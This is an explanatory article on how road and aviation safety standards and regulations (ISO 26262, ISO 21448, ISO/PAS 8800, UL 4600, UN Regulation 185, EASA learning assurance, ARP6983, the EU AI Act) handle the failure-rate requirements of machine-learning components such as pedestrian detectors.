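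A monitor's low overall error rate can also hide a high miss rate. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Their invented log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two misses, so the sample-size rule gives an upper limit of about one in 8,000 decisions for each type of error. But if only 200 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 1% of them, and the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3%.

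They also find that a less detailed log can make a monitor look better. If an assessor assumes only that the total error rate can't be zero, a good monitor might never raise a false alarm. A single false alarm then reduces the conservative confidence in the monitor to zero, and no number of later correct decisions can restore it. If the log records the same error without its type, the confidence can recover. An assessor who knows the error types therefore also needs a justified minimum rate for each type.

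Deciding which alarms were false is difficult. When a monitor makes the car brake for a pedestrian and the car doesn't hit them, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulator, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations don't account for errors in that reconstruction.

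## What do standards and regulators ask for?

Standards and regulators ask developers to write requirements for a learned component, verify that the component meets them, and argue that the whole system is safe enough. They leave developers to choose the numerical targets. For example, none of the standards and laws described here sets a limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss. In late 2026, most of the documents written specifically for machine learning were drafts or due for revision.

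### ISO 26262 and its missing input

ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when something in a car malfunctions. Engineers assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D for the highest risk. They set a safety goal for the hazard and refine that goal into functional, technical and finally software requirements, which inherit its level.

For software, the level determines how rigorously engineers must work. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the principle is that the remaining risk from software failures is acceptable if engineers develop the software with enough rigour. The standard doesn't require them to measure an error rate. It lists 83 software methods and recommends each more or less strongly depending on the level.

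Judging by their descriptions, 26 of the 83 methods either check the design against requirements or derive tests from those requirements. If a brake controller must act when a collision is less than four seconds away, a tester can try 3.9 and 4.1 seconds. A pedestrian detector has no such boundary to test. The lack of a precise requirement also affects the safety case, which has to trace the software's behaviour back through its requirements to the hazards.

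### ISO 21448 and failures without a fault

A detector can miss a pedestrian while the camera, the computer and the code all work as designed. ISO 26262 doesn't treat this as a malfunction, but ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases as "safety of the intended functionality". It applies to hazards caused by the limits of sensors and algorithms, including learned algorithms, and by foreseeable misuse.

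Engineers look for the conditions that trigger these limits, such as a low sun or unusual clothing. They also set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they will tolerate, and a validation target, the amount of evidence needed to show that the car meets that criterion. Suppose a manufacturer accepts one needless emergency stop per 100,000 hours of driving. By the sample-size rule in the previous section, the validation target would be about 300,000 hours without such a stop, or 300 hours for each of 1,000 cars.

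That target applies to the whole car. Salay and Czarnecki examined a 2018 draft and found that it covered performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle and field tests, but had no equivalent of ISO 26262's requirements for software development. The draft therefore added a way to judge the finished car but no guidance on how to specify its detector.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and AI safety requirements

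ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, addresses that gap. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by hardware faults, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" in the vehicle's AI elements. For example, a fault-free system that fails to detect a pedestrian has an output insufficiency.

Engineers begin with the safety requirements that the vehicle's design allocates to the AI system. They define the range of inputs the system will receive, then refine the requirements until they can measure whether a trained model satisfies them. For the braking car, "detect pedestrians in time to stop" might become a maximum miss rate between two distances, with separate limits for children and for darkness. Further chapters cover data and the choice of technology and architecture.

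Developers then have to argue that the evidence is enough. The document describes safety-related properties of AI systems that they can use to support a claim that there is no unreasonable risk. Robustness is one of these properties, so meeting a preservation requirement like the one Hu and colleagues propose could serve as evidence for it.

The document gives less guidance on how to set a threshold. In the contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft, the part on metrics, measurements and thresholds begins on page 54 and the next part on page 55. That is enough space to explain what a good threshold has to take into account, but not to give a method for calculating a miss rate from a collision rate. The document also covers machine learning in general, without going into detail on particular methods such as deep neural networks.

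ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a type of document that needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. It remains in force, but ISO has listed it as due for revision since February 2026.

### Safety cases under UL 4600 and the UN regulation

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. The National Academies describe it as requiring evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, including claims about design decisions, tests and ways of reducing risk. A developer who claims a detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians has to support that figure and explain why 1% is low enough. But UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum miss rate, so another developer could argue that 3% is low enough.

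The United Nations has now put a similar approach into law. Its vehicle standards forum adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation is number 185 and covers vehicles including cars, buses and trucks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

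Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures a company uses to find and control risks. The management system must cover the whole life of the automated driving system, and tests must use credible methods, such as simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

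These rules apply to systems that do the driving themselves. A car that only brakes automatically in an emergency is still covered by UN Regulation No. 152, whose tests use dummy pedestrians and which fixes the speeds and the share of runs a car may fail. An automated driving system instead has to be free of unreasonable risk, and its manufacturer has to explain what that means for each part, including the detector.

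The approach lets regulators assess designs that fixed tests don't cover, but it also makes the result depend on how well an authority can challenge a manufacturer's argument. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomes the regulations but calls them the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

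### EASA's learning assurance

Aviation authorities have gone further in describing how to develop a learned component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges, in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific authorities, that engineers may be unable to describe such a component's behaviour fully by deriving requirements from those of the system, as they do for conventional equipment. It addresses this with learning assurance, a set of objectives for the data, the training and the trained model.

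Learning assurance dates from a 2020 project by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. It follows a W instead of the V of conventional development, which has specification down one side and verification up the other. The first half of the W covers data, training and verification of the trained model. The second half covers the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, which engineers have to verify again because converting a model can change its outputs. According to the contents list of EASA's first guidance, they finish by verifying the system requirements allocated to the component.

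EASA calls a learned component and the software around it an AI/ML constituent. It asks for an operational design domain for the constituent as well as for the aircraft. The two domains can differ. For example, an aircraft may be allowed to land in light rain at any of 200 airports, while the domain of its runway detector must also cover the camera's angle, the height of the sun and the condition of the runway markings.

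*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that that narrower domain must also guide how developers select, collect and prepare the data. If the domain includes a wet runway at dusk, the data must include it too, and an assessor can check whether it does. Engineers can't make this check when the training set is the only specification.

The same work points out that EASA sets objectives but gives no guidance on which tools and methods achieve them. For example, the security chapter of EASA's 2024 guidance asks developers to consider attacks that change an input slightly to cause a wrong decision, and to verify that their countermeasures reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It doesn't specify how large a change the component has to withstand, so the developer has to choose that limit, which is the ε in any robustness proof.

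EASA also wants the level of assurance to match how much people rely on a tool. If someone independently checks everything an AI tool produces, the tool may not need qualification. By that rule, a program that labels test images would need qualification unless people check every label.

None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA published the latest version of its concept paper in June 2026, extending it to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present, and took comments until 12 August. It had begun rulemaking in November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. As EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal limits how critical a learned system may be and rules out safety-related systems that keep learning in use. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would fit the general framework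 into the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency in September 2026 as moving towards such requirements.

### ARP6983 / ED-324

Manufacturers also need an industry standard that regulators accept as a way to comply. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been developing one together since 2019, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Worked use cases are due in June 2027.

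The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before the aircraft enters service and don't change afterwards. It also excludes the two highest Development Assurance Levels, A and B. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. Developers therefore may not use the draft for a learned component whose failure could by itself destroy the aircraft.

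The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It also says a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A detector that misses some runways can be "correct" only in the sense that it misses no more than its requirement allows. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends on the threshold, which the developer derives from the system's requirements.

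### How a number reaches the component

Road and aviation standards both apply numerical failure rates to hardware and have traditionally stopped there. Software gets a level that determines how rigorously engineers develop it, but no permitted failure rate. Machine learning forces both sectors to continue the calculation, and they start from different places:

| Step | Road vehicles | Aviation |
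|---|---|---|
| Acceptable rate for the function | The manufacturer chooses and justifies it under ISO 21448 | Certification guidance gives it by severity, such as 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a "major" failure |
| Effect of the risk on development | ASIL A to D sets the strength of the recommended methods | The assurance level sets the objectives; the draft stops at C |
| Number for the learned component | The developer sets metrics and thresholds under ISO/PAS 8800 | The developer sets performance thresholds from the system's requirements |

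In aviation, the developer can't negotiate the required failure rate. Level C normally corresponds to major failures, so a learned component that could cause one by itself would have to do so less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Testers would need about 300,000 independent hours without a failure to support that claim, compared with 3 billion for a catastrophic failure at 10⁻⁹. SAE International and EUROCAE justify the Level C cap as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, but it also limits claims to failure rates that testing might be able to support.

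The last step is equally unresolved in both sectors. At ten images a second, a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour allows one wrong image in 3.6 billion if a single wrong image causes a failure. If a failure takes a run of wrong images, the allowable error rate per image depends on how errors cluster, as in the braking example, and neither sector's documents prescribe a model of clustering.

### Rules across sectors

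ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers functional safety and AI across industries. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class under existing safety standards. Existing standards aren't enough for the second class, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and find methods to achieve them, which they can't do for the third. A pedestrian detector probably belongs in the second class if the team can state measurable requirements for it and otherwise in the third, so the classification depends partly on the specification.

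TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can only inform engineers, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can impose requirements.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and keep it throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The article doesn't define what level is appropriate. A provider could meet the reporting requirement by giving an average precision of 0.68, but a brake engineer would learn almost nothing from that figure about missed pedestrians at close range.

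Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discussion On Draft Guidelines* explains that AI can be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act either because it is in a product that falls under EU safety law or because it has a listed use, such as in critical infrastructure. The duties for high-risk AI were to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

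Cars and aircraft are mostly outside these duties, even when a learned component in them counts as high-risk. For products with their own approval systems, the Act requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for the sector. Article 108 does this for aviation, and similar articles cover motor vehicles. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Article 108. A pedestrian detector in a car therefore doesn't have to comply with Article 15 on either date, unless vehicle rules adopt that article's content. A learned component that helps manage road traffic could have to comply directly from December 2027, because the listed uses include safety components of traffic management.

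### Process or numbers

Engineers disagree about whether a component needs numerical requirements or whether evidence of a careful development process is enough. The disagreement is older than machine learning. Ordinary software doesn't wear out, and the same input always produces the same failure, so many engineers hold that it has no failure rate and certify it on the quality of its development.

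In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2023) reports that the committee behind ARP6983 is divided over failure rates for learned models, just as opinions are divided over conventional software. He also says that EASA's guidance accepts failure rates for learned models, which he thinks contradicts the agency's position that software has none.

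The objection to failure rates is weak for a pedestrian detector. The detector may miss the pedestrian in a given image every time, but the car meets different pedestrians, and testers can estimate the share it misses on a given set of roads. Learned detectors also fail far more often than certified software is expected to, which makes their failure rates much easier to measure.

Defenders of process have better arguments. Tests can't confirm very low failure rates, so requiring a rate of 10⁻⁹ might only encourage developers to produce a calculation that nobody can check. An average can also hide a problem that a review would find. SMIRK's component kept its average miss rate within the 7% limit, but apparently exceeded that limit for the construction worker. A reviewer could have predicted this without a test by asking what the people in the training images were wearing.

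But process evidence was persuasive for ordinary software largely because people could trace the code to requirements, which they can't do with a neural network. The same process can also produce models that behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers would all have received the same mark in a process audit, even though they performed differently on pixelated images.

A careful process therefore can't replace a numerical requirement on a detector, but it determines whether the measured result is credible. Testers can report a 1% miss rate even if the test images don't represent the roads or the labels are wrong, and an assessor can tell only from records of how the team collected and checked them. The current documents require much of that record. They are weaker on how to derive the limit itself, so an authority that receives a threshold of 93% still has to ask the developer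 how many collisions that threshold would allow.
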